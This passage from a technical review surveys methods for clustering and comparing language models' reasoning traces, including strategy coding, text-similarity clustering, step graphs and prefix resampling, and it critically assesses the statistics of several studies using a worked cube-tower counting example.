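1. Two AI coders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, each receive the problem, its list of human strategies, four worked examples of coding and the solution.
2. Each coder picks the matching strategy from the list or answers "novel", and marks validity and correctness.
3. Where the two coders disagree, a person decides. This happened for 184 of 924 solutions, about one in five.
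4. Valid and correct novel solutions get new strategy numbers.

Fixed labels make results easier to compare. If traces from two models both match the second strategy on a problem's list, the models used the same strategy, even if they were tested months apart. The judge can label a new trace without relabelling the old ones, whereas adding a trace to a partition may change the other groups. The list also shows which known strategies a model never used, which can't be learned from a partition of its own traces.

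The drawback is that someone has to write the list. Yang and colleagues used only 80 problems for this reason, and a new problem without published solutions would have no list. The list is also not entirely independent of the models, because the team revised it in a few cases after the models' solutions revealed further distinctions or equivalences.

The amount of text also differs between the procedures. The table assumes 16 traces of 6,300 tokens each, the average length Althoubi found for Qwen3 with thinking on. It also assumes 200 tokens per summary and two groups per chunk, and excludes the instructions, the problem and the list of strategies.

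| Procedure | Calls | Longest input (tokens) | Total input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traces in one prompt | 1 | 100,800 | 100,800 |
| Two chunks of eight, then four representatives | 3 | 50,400 | 126,000 |
| One summary per trace, then grouping | 17 | 6,300 | 104,000 |
| Two coders match each trace to a list | 32 | 6,300 | 201,600 |

Summarising adds little to the total input, since the judge reads each trace once either way, but it also has to write 16 summaries. Matching takes twice as much reading here only because there are two coders. The human work probably costs more than the model calls. Yang and colleagues' coders also had far less to read than the table suggests, because they never saw full traces. They worked from solutions that the models had to return as a strategy name, a short summary of the method, the key steps and the final answer.

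### What models find when asked for variety

Yang and colleagues gave each of 80 problems to four leading models under two prompts, one asking for a solution and the other for as many distinct strategies as possible. Every model solved at least 95% of the problems under the first prompt. Under the second, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 184 distinct valid strategies, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 152, GPT-5.4 produced 151 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 110. The models averaged between 1.4 and 2.3 strategies per problem, compared with 2.7 in the human solutions. The gaps were largest in geometry and number theory.

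The totals include valid strategies that are missing from the list of 217 human strategies, so they aren't shares of that list. Together the four models found 50 strategies that weren't on it. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human list collects the work of a whole community and each model answered once.

Yang and colleagues ran the multiple-strategy prompt twice more on 20 of the problems. Each extra run produced fewer new strategies, and after three runs the strongest model had produced 39 of the 55 human strategies for those problems (71%). More runs might produce some of the missing 16, but the shrinking gains suggest that repeating the same prompt is an inefficient way to find them.

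Asking for variety can also make a model less accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 solved eight problems when asked for a single solution that it failed to solve when asked for several, while the reverse happened for only one problem. Its accuracy in geometry fell from 100% to 75%, even though a problem counted as solved if at least one strategy was correct.

These results cover the strategies a model can list on request, not the ones it uses when someone samples the same question repeatedly. A model that writes several strategies in one response can avoid repeating the earlier ones because they are in its context, but separate samples don't share a context. If a model uses its most common strategy 90% of the time, ten independent traces will all use it with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, even if the model could describe an alternative when asked. A strategy that the model can describe but never samples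 doesn't help explain why ten sampled traces disagree.

Hu and colleagues matched unprompted samples to human strategies on a small scale. For each of 20 AIME problems, they collected several human solutions, merged those with the same core idea, and checked by hand which of these methods appeared among the correct answers in 32 samples. They compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after they trained it. The two versions covered the same share of the human methods on 16 problems, and the trained version covered more on the other four. On one geometry problem, the original model used two of the five human methods and the trained model used all five. On a counting problem, the original used one of four and the trained model used three. The trained model still did not use dynamic programming, which builds the count up from smaller cases.

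## Sorting traces by the similarity of their text

Another way to group traces, which takes less compute, is to turn each one into a list of numbers and use a standard clustering algorithm to group lists that are close together. This needs no judge, definition of a strategy, or list of known methods. However, the groups depend on whatever makes two texts similar, which is often something other than the solution method.

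### From text to clusters

The simplest list has one entry per word, giving the number of times that word appears in the trace. A common refinement, TF-IDF, gives less weight to words that appear in most of the traces. Unlike word counts, an embedding model can capture the similarity in meaning between "row" and "line-up", but it has to compress a trace of thousands of words into a single list.

The usual measure of how far apart two lists u and v lie is the cosine distance:

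d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. For word counts, it is 1 when the texts have no words in common. Take three one-line traces, invented for the cube-tower problem:

- **A:** "Line up nine cubes, so 1260 towers."
- **B:** "Line up nine cubes, times three, so 3780 towers."
- **C:** "Each tower extends to one full row, so 1260."

A and C both rely on the one-to-one mapping, while B wrongly treats the leftover colour as a free choice. Measured by word counts, however, A is closer to B than to C. A has seven words, B has nine, and they share six, so their distance is 1 − 6/√(7 × 9) = 0.244. A and C share only "so" and "1260", so their distance is 0.748.

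Two clustering algorithms are common. K-means starts with k centres, assigns each trace to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its traces and repeats until the groups settle. Hierarchical clustering starts with every trace on its own and keeps merging the two closest groups. Either way, someone has to decide how many groups there should be, often with the help of the silhouette score. For trace i, let a be its average distance to the other traces in its group, and b its average distance to the traces in the nearest other group. Then

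s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score for a clustering is the average silhouette over all traces. It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. If we group A with B, the silhouette of A is (0.748 − 0.244)/0.748 = 0.67. If we group A with C, which is correct, it is −0.67. The score only measures how well the groups fit the distances, so it doesn't measure whether the distances are misleading.

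The silhouette is also undefined for a single group, so picking the number of groups with the best score always gives at least two, even if all the traces use one strategy. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) have the same problem in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, where they cluster short answers by embedding instead of by entailment. They use a different index of compactness and separation, but their search also starts at two clusters unless the embeddings are nearly identical. They point out that merging different meanings makes the entropy too low and splitting paraphrases makes it too high. To limit both errors, they reject loose clusters and stop adding clusters once the gains shrink. But they tune the thresholds for each model and dataset by how well the resulting entropy predicts wrong answers, which requires questions with known answers.

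### Shared setup and rewording

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures of text distance to two properties of mathematical solutions. One is scaffolding, the material that most correct solutions to a problem contain whatever their approach, such as restated conditions, common setup steps and the answer format. To measure it, they take each word in a solution and find the share of the problem's correct solutions that contain it. They average these shares over the words in each solution, then over all the solutions. The median across problems was 61.2%. This figure overstates how much mathematics the solutions share because it counts ordinary words such as "the", but those words also affect the text distances.

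They then split the 20 problems for which people had compared pairs of solutions into halves with low and high overlap. They tested two measures, the cosine distance between embeddings and the bigram distance, the share of adjacent word pairs that two solutions do not have in common. Both were much worse at telling different approaches from identical ones in the high-overlap half. Each half has only ten problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it has a plausible explanation. When two solutions share most of their text, the few lines that contain the decisive idea hardly change the distance.

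The other property is that one approach can be worded in many ways. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. After these local changes, solutions with the same approach were further apart than original solutions with different approaches. Changing the whole presentation as well, for example from verbose to compact, added little to the distance.

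This comparison is somewhat unfair to text similarity, because Lee and colleagues reworded only the pairs that shared an approach. Rewording the other pairs would probably have increased the distance between them too. Samples from one model may also vary less in wording than deliberate paraphrases do. Still, the test shows that no fixed distance marks where a new strategy begins.

### From two strategies to three

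Lee and colleagues also tested whether text measures can rank sets of solutions by variety. They took correct solutions that their judge had already grouped by approach and drew two sets of four, one covering exactly one more approach than the other. A measure succeeded if it scored the more varied set higher, so guessing would succeed half the time. They repeated this 500 times per problem for solutions from three models. Besides bigram and embedding distance, they tested a second measure of word overlap, the share of distinct equations in a set, and Reasoning Path Divergence, a step-by-step measure described below.

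All the measures did well at distinguishing one approach from two, but much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four. The pattern was the same with sets of six solutions, with four other embedding models, and on problems from OlympiadBench.

Part of the drop follows from the design of the test. For most of these measures, the score of a set is the average distance over its six pairs of solutions, and the number of pairs that combine different approaches changes by very different amounts:

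| Comparison | Solutions per approach | Pairs that combine approaches |
|---|---|---|
| One approach against two | 4 against 2, 2 | 0 against 4 |
| Two against three | 2, 2 against 2, 1, 1 | 4 against 5 |
| Three against four | 2, 1, 1 against 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 against 6 |

A measure would pass all three comparisons if it gave a short distance to every pair of traces with the same approach and a long distance to every other pair. Real distances vary so much within both kinds of pair that the variation easily hides a change in one pair out of six. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by comparing single pairs. Embedding distance was the weakest measure for all three models, and plain bigram overlap was the best for two.

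The gap between wording and strategy also appears in training. Lee and colleagues tested DIVER, a method that gives correct solutions extra reward when their wording overlaps little with that of the others. Text diversity rose during training, but 80.6% of the gain came from larger differences between solutions with the same approach. Strategy coverage fell, as it does under ordinary GRPO. Average coverage over three training runs was 1.61 for DIVER, 1.71 for GRPO and 1.69 for a method that rewards embedding distance. These differences are within run-to-run variation, so rewarding varied text did not preserve varied strategies.

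### Two thousand traces without clear groups

In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to help decide whether a logical formula can be made true. The model picks a variable and writes one to three sentences of reasoning with each choice. The software then splits the formula into two pieces, the "cubes" of the title, one where the variable is true and one where it is false. A judge had sorted 388 of these traces into known selection rules, such as choosing the variable that appears most often. Erata and colleagues clustered the traces to find out whether these labels reflected real differences in reasoning or just random variation between runs.

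They took 2,000 traces, 400 from each of five runs, and masked the numbers so that the clusters would not just follow the individual formulas. They computed TF-IDF scores for single words and word pairs, compressed these to 50 dimensions and ran k-means with between 3 and 10 clusters. The best silhouette score was 0.088, with 10 clusters. As a rule of thumb, well-separated clusters score above 0.5.

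The weak clusters followed recurring vocabulary, such as "clause frequency" in one and "positive negative forms" in another. Erata and colleagues conclude that the wording does not cleanly recover the judge's strategy labels and does not depend on which run produced a trace. They state that each of the five runs supplies between 21% and 31% of every cluster, but this range can't be right, because five shares of at least 21% would add up to at least 105%. The runs may well be evenly spread despite this error.

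The traces may still contain strategies despite the low score. Many traces cite several rules at once, so clean groups may not exist, and each trace is only one to three sentences long, which gives an algorithm little text to compare. The best score also came with the largest number of clusters tried, so more clusters might have raised it. Finally, the traces cover many different formulas, whereas someone studying disagreement would cluster the traces for one problem.

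### Comparing traces step by step

Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, try to remove the wording before they measure distance. A language model, Qwen3-14B, first reduces each solution to a short ordered list of step summaries, and an embedding model encodes every summary separately. Suppose the shorter solution A has steps a₁, …, aₘ and the longer solution B has steps b₁, …, bₙ. Each step of A is matched with the closest step of B, and the divergence is the average of these smallest distances:

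D(A, B) = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ d(aᵢ, bⱼ)

If A has three steps whose closest matches in B lie at distances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, the divergence is 0.25. Several steps of A can match the same step of B, and their order does not matter. A solution that only adds detail to another therefore stays close to it, because every step of the shorter one has a counterpart in the longer one.

The same rule can also produce a divergence close to zero when two answers rest on different arguments. This can happen if the longer trace tries the shorter one's method, abandons it and succeeds with another. Shared setup also lowers the divergence. In the example, two routine steps bring the average down to 0.25 even though the third step, which may be the decisive one, has no close match. The clusters also depend on what is embedded. In *Towards Generalizable Representations of Mathematical Strategies* (2026), embeddings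 of algebraic expressions clustered by problem, while embeddings of the transitions between them clustered by type of operation.

Ju and colleagues tested the measure on 100 problems with at least ten solutions each. For each problem, every method picked the two solutions it rated most different, and a separate judge decided whether the two used different strategies.

| How the pair was chosen | Pairs with different strategies |
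|---|---|
| At random | 27% |
| Embeddings of the full text | 40% |
| A language model reading all the summaries | 44% |
| Embeddings of whole summaries | 48% |
| Reasoning Path Divergence | 53% |

Most of the gain over full-text embeddings comes from summarising. Matching the steps adds five points, which could be chance with 100 problems. Some of the failures were also unavoidable. Ju and colleagues drew the 100 problems from a collection of 1,600, and a judge had found that for 58% of that collection all the solutions followed essentially one strategy. A procedure that always returns at least two clusters would split every one of these. At that rate, only about 42 of the 100 problems would have a pair to find, yet three of the methods did better than that. The judge in the test probably drew finer distinctions than the judge that produced the 58%.

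Ju and colleagues developed the measure to select training data. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 problems with three divergent solutions each and another on 300 problems with one solution each. The first copy was more likely to get at least one of 16 samples right, by an average of 2.8 points over three benchmarks. Accuracy with a single sample was about the same for both, as one would expect if training on divergent solutions mainly added variety.

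A later comparison by Lee and colleagues was less favourable, as Reasoning Path Divergence did no better than simple bigram overlap at separating pairs. Ju and colleagues had not compared it with a word-overlap measure. They had also used long traces, where summarising removes a lot of text. Lee and colleagues used correct solutions from base models and drew pairs at random instead of looking for the most extreme one. The measure may be better at finding one unusual solution in a batch of long traces than at sorting the whole batch.

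### Removing near-duplicates

Petullo, George and colleagues (2026), in *VecCISC*, use text clusters for a more modest purpose, to make weighted voting cheaper. In the version of weighted voting they start from, known as CISC, a language model acting as a critic reads every trace and rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. The answer with the largest total wins. With 20 samples this means 20 extra calls per question. VecCISC reduces them as follows:

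1. Embed each of the 20 traces.
2. Put traces with the same final answer together.
3. Cluster the traces within each answer into K clusters, or fewer if the answer has fewer than K traces.
4. Send the critic only the trace closest to the centre of each cluster, then hold the weighted vote.

Petullo and colleagues tested this with five models on five multiple-choice benchmarks and chose K for each combination of model and benchmark on a held-out fifth of the questions. K-means reduced the critic's calls by 34.7% and its tokens by 36.2%, while hierarchical clustering reduced them by 30.2% and 31.7%. Average accuracy with hierarchical clustering was at least as high as with CISC in all 25 combinations, and at most 0.7 points higher. K-means was less reliable and lost 2.7 points with Mistral 7B on GPQA.

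The headline claim of 47% fewer tokens overall doesn't follow from these figures. The critic accounts for 77% of all tokens, so cutting its tokens by 36.2% reduces the total by about 28%. In the control experiment, which picked traces at random within each answer, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.7% on CommonsenseQA, against 77.4% with clustering. Petullo and colleagues attribute the gap to clustering, but its size is hard to explain because both versions should pass on a similar number of traces for each answer.

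One VecCISC example shows how little these clusters have to do with strategy. All 20 traces for a question about the sport in the 1996 film *Kingpin* make the same argument, that the film is about bowling. Hierarchical clustering, set to nine clusters, separates them largely by phrasing and by whether they go through the other options one by one. Nine is therefore far too high as a count of strategies, but for VecCISC it only means that the critic evaluates nine traces when one would have been enough, which is still fewer than 20. In another example, a trace turned into gibberish halfway through, but it shared a cluster with two sound traces and was not the closest to the centre, so the critic never had to evaluate it.

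Near-duplicate removal can tolerate errors that would make a count of strategies wrong. Splitting one argument into several clusters wastes a few calls to the critic. Merging two arguments for the same answer means the critic judges only one of them, which often won't change the vote. Very similar texts usually share an argument, though very different texts may too. The exceptions are pairs like traces A and B, where a few words change the argument, but VecCISC keeps those two apart because they end in different answers.

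That safeguard also makes the clusters useless for explaining why answers differ. A casework trace that omits the green case and ends with 700 can never be in the same cluster as the casework traces that end with 1260, even though they all follow the same strategy.

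## Mapping the steps that many traces share

Traces with different answers may have most of their steps in common. In the cube-tower problem, the casework trace that ends in 700 can match the ones that end in 1260 up to the point where it should count the green case. A graph of the steps can show where traces diverge, which a distance between whole texts doesn't. To build one, researchers cut all the traces for a problem into short pieces, merge the pieces that mean the same thing, and draw an arrow from each piece to the next. Each trace is then a path through the graph, and paths fork where the traces start to differ.

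Similar graphs can describe the structure of a single trace. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to group the paragraphs of one trace into steps and label whether each step supports, contradicts or has no bearing on each later one. It then computes the share of steps with more than one outgoing link (the branching ratio) and the share with more than one incoming link (the convergence ratio). A casework solution for the cube towers might have five steps: the setup, one count per colour and the sum. The setup supports all three counts and all three support the sum, so both ratios are 1/5. The paper reports that such ratios correlate strongly with accuracy. But the fork in this example comes from one strategy that needs three counts, so finding rival strategies takes a graph of many traces.

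### One graph from a thousand traces

Semantic step clustering builds a graph from 1,000 traces by one model for one prompt. The researchers who developed it used math problems and short puzzles, mostly with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The procedure is as follows:

1. Cut every trace into chunks. A hand-written decision tree splits sentences that combine several ideas, such as a new fact and a calculation.
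2. Compute an embedding for each chunk and apply hierarchical clustering, merging two clusters only if every pair of chunks in the result has a cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance) of at least 0.75.
3. Ask a judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, about borderline pairs of clusters, and merge some of those too.
4. Make each cluster a node, and draw an arrow wherever one node directly follows another in a trace.

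The graph takes up about a thirty-fifth of the space of the original text. On average over six puzzles, a trace of 316 tokens becomes a path of 33 nodes. These traces are about a twentieth as long as those Althoubi measured for Qwen3 with thinking on, and longer ones probably contain more detours and rechecking. Even with such short traces, the graphs are hard to read. The team's plot of 100 traces for a puzzle about brothers and sisters was a dense tangle with no obvious structure.

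Merging steps also discards what came before each step in its trace. Suppose one trace for the cube towers adds up the three cases, writes "so that makes 1260" and stops. Another counts the line-ups, writes the same sentence and then multiplies by three. Both pass through the same node, so the graph contains a path from the casework to 3780 that appears in neither trace. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) avoids some of this by merging prefixes (everything in a trace up to a given step) that have similar embeddings. Two traces then share a node only if their earlier steps are also similar. But this method misses a step shared late in two otherwise different traces.

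### Semantic drift

The merging rule matters because chunks have the same problem as whole traces: a chain of close matches can connect two that don't match. Take four chunks, invented for the cube-tower problem:

1. "Put all nine cubes in a row."
2. "Put eight of the nine cubes in a row."
3. "Eight of the nine cubes go in and one stays out."
4. "The cube that stays out is green."

Suppose the similarities are 0.85 between chunks 1 and 2, 0.80 between 2 and 3, 0.85 between 3 and 4, 0.60 between chunks two places apart, and 0.40 between 1 and 4. The table shows the result of applying different rules to these values.

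| Two clusters merge if | Resulting clusters |
|---|---|
| any pair of chunks reaches 0.75 | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| the average over pairs reaches 0.55 | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| the average over pairs reaches 0.75 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} |
| every pair reaches 0.75 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} |

The team calls the failure in the top row semantic drift. An early version of its method merged any chunks that were similar enough, then any clusters that GPT-4o-mini judged equivalent, and some of the resulting clusters combined unrelated ideas. The current version requires every pair in a cluster to be similar and applies GPT-4o-mini's judgments more strictly. If two clusters have an average similarity above 0.75, GPT-4o-mini is shown a few typical sentences from each, and a "yes" links them. The Leiden algorithm, a standard tool for finding densely connected groups in a network, then picks out groups that have at least half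 of all possible links. Requiring every link proved too strict. The looser rule still allows some drift, since four clusters linked in a chain have three of six possible links and just meet the threshold, although a chain of five falls short with four of ten.

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) merges clusters when their average similarity reaches 0.55, then has a judge check that the steps in each cluster are equivalent. It uses a different embedding model, so this threshold isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, but a looser threshold makes the result depend more on the judge. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) merges repeated steps within a single trace. If step 2 repeats step 1 and step 3 repeats step 2, all three become one node. Only 10.8% of the steps are involved in any repetition,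 which limits the damage from wrongly matching two steps.

A strict rule can leave two wordings of one step in separate nodes, so that two traces appear to diverge where they differ only in phrasing. The paper on semantic step clustering reports that most of its clusters looked sensible on inspection, with the occasional poor one. Such an inspection can catch a cluster full of unrelated ideas, but it is less likely to catch a step scattered over several nodes.

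### Predicting where a partial trace will end

The procedure would produce a graph from any collection of texts, so the team also tested whether its graphs contain useful information about the model's reasoning. The test uses prefix resampling, which means cutting a trace short and sampling many new continuations. For each puzzle, the team took about 100 prefixes of random length from the 1,000 traces, sampled 150 continuations of each, and recorded the share that ended in the correct answer. The task is to predict this share from the prefix alone.

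A single continuation can't serve as the target because it depends on chance. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, who published nine tasks for testing methods of analysing reasoning traces, give the example of a model asked to pick a random number from 1 to 100. A prefix may make low numbers more likely, but one sampled number isn't enough to show this. With N continuations and a true share p, the standard error of the measured share is √(p(1 − p)/N). For 150 continuations it is at most 0.04. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026), which tracks how the distribution of answers changes during a trace, uses 16 continuations per prefix, so its standard error can reach 0.125.

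Some uses need far fewer continuations. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) regenerates the rest of each trace once and checks whether the answer stays the same. Correct answers reappear more often than wrong ones, so a repeated answer is more likely to be correct, even though one continuation reveals little about a given prefix.

To make a prediction from the graph, the team converts the prefix into a sequence of nodes and looks for the traces that match it best. Nodes count for more if they say a lot about the outcome. Each node's weight is 1 − H, where H is the entropy of the split between right and wrong answers among the traces through it, in base-2 logarithms so that an even split gives 1. An invented prefix for the cube towers illustrates the effect:

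| Step in the prefix | Traces through it that end correctly | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| List the cubes by colour | 50% | 0 |
| Count 1260 line-ups of nine cubes | 70% | 0.12 |
| Any of three colours can be left over | 2% | 0.86 |

A trace with all three steps in this order scores 0.98, while one with only the first two scores 0.12. The method slides a window of the same length as the prefix along each trace and keeps the best score, so the match can occur anywhere. The prediction is the average outcome of the 20 best-matching traces, weighted by their scores. Steps that appear in both right and wrong traces get almost no weight, so the method largely avoids the problem Lee and colleagues found, where shared setup distorts text distances.

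The team tuned the method on one AIME problem and tested it on six puzzles of its own. It compared the graph with five baselines:

- Google's Gemini 3 Pro reads the prefix.
- Gemini 3 Pro reads the prefix and 20 sample traces.
- An embedding of the whole prefix is compared with embeddings of whole traces.
- The sliding window uses sentence embeddings in place of nodes.
- The sliding window uses chunk embeddings in place of nodes.

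Error here is the root mean square difference between the predicted and measured shares. The graph had the lowest average error over the six puzzles, although Gemini with 20 traces came close. The other four baselines did worse than a constant guess of 50%. No method did very well. The strongest evidence for the graph is its comparison with the chunk embeddings, which use the same pieces of text and the same matching procedure but no clusters, so merging the steps evidently helped.

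The advantage comes mainly from prefixes whose outcome is nearly settled. When at least 90% of a prefix's continuations had the same outcome, right or wrong, the graph and the better Gemini baseline did about equally well, and the methods without clusters did very poorly. In the middle range, all the methods performed similarly. When the outcome was close to even, the graph beat Gemini but lost to the methods without clusters, which predicted between 30% and 50% for most prefixes regardless of the text. The graph is therefore better for detecting that a trace has already taken a decisive step than for estimating the odds before that step.

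Some details of the test weaken the result. Each prefix comes from a trace in the graph, so unless the team excluded that trace, it and its known answer will usually be among the best matches. The effect is probably small, because each average includes 20 traces. One of the six puzzles also seems to have a wrong answer key. It asks how many positive integers n below 500 make the sum 1³ + 2³ + … + n³ leave a remainder of n when divided by n + 1. The sum is n²(n + 1)²/4, which leaves a remainder of either 0 or (n + 1)/2, so only n = 1 works, but the listed answer is 379. For this puzzle, the methods were apparently predicting how often the model makes one particular mistake.

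Gemini's poor performance without sample traces is consistent with a result from Ivanova and colleagues, who asked GPT-5.2 to read part of a trace by Qwen3-32B and predict whether the reasoning would end within the next 100 tokens. GPT-5.2 predicted an end for most prefixes, although the reasoning was about to end in only half of them. Simple classifiers trained on word frequencies or on the model's internal activations did far better. On another task, detecting atypical answers, most of the methods they tried were close to chance. A strong model that reads one trace closely can evidently miss patterns that are easier to find across many traces.

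### Labelling strategies by keyword

Nodes of ten tokens or so are too small to show which strategy a trace follows. The same team therefore developed a coarser method, algorithmic step clustering. Having a language model label the traces directly proved brittle, so the team uses the model only to write a list of keywords:

1. Give a strong model, such as Gemini 3, about 100 of the 1,000 traces. It names the main strategies and lists words or phrases typical of each.
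2. Search all 1,000 traces for these keywords. A chunk that contains one gets the label of that strategy.
3. Use the labelled chunks to mark where one strategy gives way to another, and label the chunks in between accordingly. A strategy has to last for at least a couple of sentences, which removes some spurious switches.
4. Draw a graph with one node per strategy and arrows showing how often traces move from one to another.

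This takes little compute because the strong model reads only a tenth of the traces, and every trace gets its labels from the same list. But a strategy that appears in 10 of the 1,000 traces has about a 35% chance of being absent from the 100 that the model reads. It then has no keywords, and its traces get other labels. Keywords also can't distinguish using a method from mentioning it. A trace in which calculus is considered and rejected may still be labeled as using calculus for a few sentences.

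The team checked the method on prompts where it knew what structure to expect. In one, the model had to track down a software bug by choosing between two hypotheses, each with two follow-up tests. The graph formed the expected tree, with no arrows between tests of different hypotheses. Some arrows ran from a test back to the other hypothesis, as the model reconsidered its choice. This is an easy case, because the prompt names the hypotheses and tests and practically supplies the keywords.

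Another prompt asks for the minimum of x² + y² when x + y = 10. Calculus, completing the square and the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means all lead to x = y = 5, and the graph has separate starting points that meet at this step. A strong arrow from there back to the inequality suggests that gpt-oss-20b often uses the inequality as a check. In a third problem, with two unknowns x and y, one step gpt-oss-20b used was to treat x and y as the roots of a simple quadratic, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. These checks show that the method can find the outline of a problem, but they don't measure how often it mislabels a trace, because none of them compares the labels of individual traces with labels by people.

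In the most informative example, the problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. One method converts it to decimal, which gives 419,430. This lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so the number has 19 binary digits. The other method replaces each of the five digits with four binary digits, which makes 20, and drops the leading zero of the first group, 0110, leaving 19. Many traces switch between the methods repeatedly. Some go back and forth six times, apparently to recheck the result.

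If we labelled such traces by their final method, the label would depend on where the rechecking happened to stop. Switching methods also affects how we should interpret agreement between traces. A trace that omits the leading zero gives 20, but a later conversion to decimal could expose the error. Ten traces that all checked 19 by both methods are therefore better evidence than ten that each used only one, but a single label per trace would hide this difference.

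### Counting the traces behind each step

A merged graph can also show how widely traces agree on the steps behind an answer. Parulekar and colleagues sample three traces from each of four open models, 12 per question, and use a language model to list the steps of each trace together with the premises that each step depends on. Their arrows therefore stand for logical support instead of order in the text. After merging equivalent steps, they give each step c a weight:

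W(c) = α(c) × max over h of φ(h)

Here α(c) is the share of traces that contain step c, h ranges over the sets of premises used for c in the traces, and φ(h) is the average weight of the premises in h. A basic fact has no premises, so its weight is α(c). The method selects the answer with the highest weight.

Suppose 12 traces for the cube towers split evenly between 1260 and 3780. All 12 include the facts and the count of 1260 line-ups, so that step has weight 1. The six traces that end in 1260 also contain the premise that each line-up gives exactly one tower, which has weight 0.5. The answer 1260 then has weight 0.5 × (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375. Of the six traces that end in 3780, two contain the premise that the leftover cube can have any colour (weight 0.17), and the other four each contain a different reason. The best-supported version of the 3780 answer has weight 0.5 × (1 + 0.17)/2 = 0.29,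 so the method selects 1260.

However, leaving out a doubtful premise can raise an answer's weight under this formula. If one of those other four traces goes straight from the line-ups to 3780 without giving a reason, its only premise has weight 1, and 3780 wins with 0.5. Parulekar and colleagues checked that the arguments for competing answers are about equally deep on average, but one can't tell from depth whether a trace skipped a premise.

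Over seven benchmarks in law, science, medicine, narrative reasoning and logic, the weighted graph was right 69.4% of the time and a plain majority vote 69.0%, but the graph used about four times as many tokens. The graph is more useful for inspecting a disagreement. In one question about US tax law, the 12 traces split 6–6. The best-supported arguments on both sides started from the same facts, which 10 to 12 traces stated, but the losing argument contained a wrong value for 28% of $33,217, a step that only two traces supported. The even split was therefore due at least partly to an arithmetic error.

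Parulekar and colleagues tested 18 people, who were about equally good at finding the central step and the point where two answers diverge whether they used graphs (82%), vote tallies (82%) or debate transcripts (79%). They were fastest with the graphs, taking a median of 3.4 minutes per question, compared with 5.1 for the tallies and 4.4 for the transcripts. The researchers also found that traces from different models shared 28.5% of their steps. Traces from one model shared 36.9%, so the merging procedure left most steps unmatched even there.

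### Blaming every step of a wrong trace

Once steps are clustered, researchers can look for the clusters that lead to errors. Parupudi (2025), in *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this across problems instead of within one. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo wrote one trace, at temperature 0, for each of 1,000 GSM8K problems and got 849 right. Parupudi embedded every sentence and grouped the sentences with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and doesn't need a preset number of clusters. A cluster's correctness rate is the share of its sentences that come from traces with a correct answer. The rate was 100% for a cluster about the total cost of items and 0% for one about combinations with restrictions. Parupudi concludes that the model masters some kinds of reasoning and fails completely at others, in a way that people don't.

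This scoring is flawed because it counts every sentence of a wrong trace as failed. If a trace for the cube towers has the right colours and the right counts of 280 and 420 but then omits the green case, the correct sentences count against their clusters as much as the wrong total does. Parupudi defends the rule by arguing that one error invalidates the whole trace. That is a fair way to grade a trace, but it gives little information about which sentence caused the failure. A cluster can get a low rate simply because its sentences tend to occur in hard problems.

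The clusters are also small. The one with a rate of 0% has 11 sentences, which Parupudi's text describes as about combinations of toppings, so the sentences may all come from one or two problems. If they were independent, the chance that all 11 belonged to wrong traces would be 0.151¹¹, or about one in a billion. If they all come from one trace, the chance is 15%. The significance test treats sentences as independent, which makes the result look much stronger than it is. The clusters are also numbered up to at least 172, so a few extreme rates would turn up by chance.

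Parupudi's other analysis avoids the main flaw by using GPT-4o-mini to find the first error in each of the 151 wrong traces. GPT-4o-mini attributed 75 errors to faulty reasoning, 50 to calculation and 17 to misreading the problem. The rest were invented facts or unclassified. Nobody checked these labels against human judgement, and because each problem has only one trace, they can't show whether the model would repeat the mistake.

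The node weights in the prefix-prediction test similarly rely on outcomes, but they come from many traces for the same problem. Setup steps appear in both right and wrong traces, so they are not blamed for failures. A correct step that follows an error is still blamed. For example, "3 × 1260 = 3780" is correct arithmetic, but nearly every trace that contains it ends in the wrong answer. To find the step that caused the failure, one can sample continuations from just before and just after each step and look for where the share of correct answers drops.

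## Comparing the intermediate results and claims of traces

Sampling new continuations can show where a trace goes wrong, but we have to compare the claims in the traces to find out what the error is. A commitment is an intermediate result, an assumption or a reading of the question that is stated in a trace and that later steps depend on. In the cube-tower problem, "there are 1260 line-ups of nine cubes" and "the leftover cube can be any of three colours" are both commitments. The mapping trace that ends in 1260 and the trace that ends in 3780 share the first commitment but differ on the second.

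Grouping traces by commitments takes four steps:

1. List the intermediate values, the assumptions and the reading of the question in each trace.
2. Put equivalent commitments in one form, so that 9!/(2!3!4!) and 1260 count as the same value.
3. Record whether each trace asserts, denies or omits each commitment.
4. Find the earliest commitment that separates traces with different answers. "Earliest" refers to the order in which claims depend on each other, because a trace may state its reading of the question only at the end.

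Published methods cover parts of the first three steps. *ConsensusBench* (Yan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extracts the results that correct solutions share, rewrites them in equivalent forms and checks which of them another trace contains. Parulekar and colleagues, whose graphs record logical support, also extract the premises behind each step. But checking whether a claim is present doesn't distinguish a trace that denies it from one that never mentions it, and neither method looks for the earliest point of difference. Those parts of the procedure are still only proposed, and none of the studies below tests the whole procedure.

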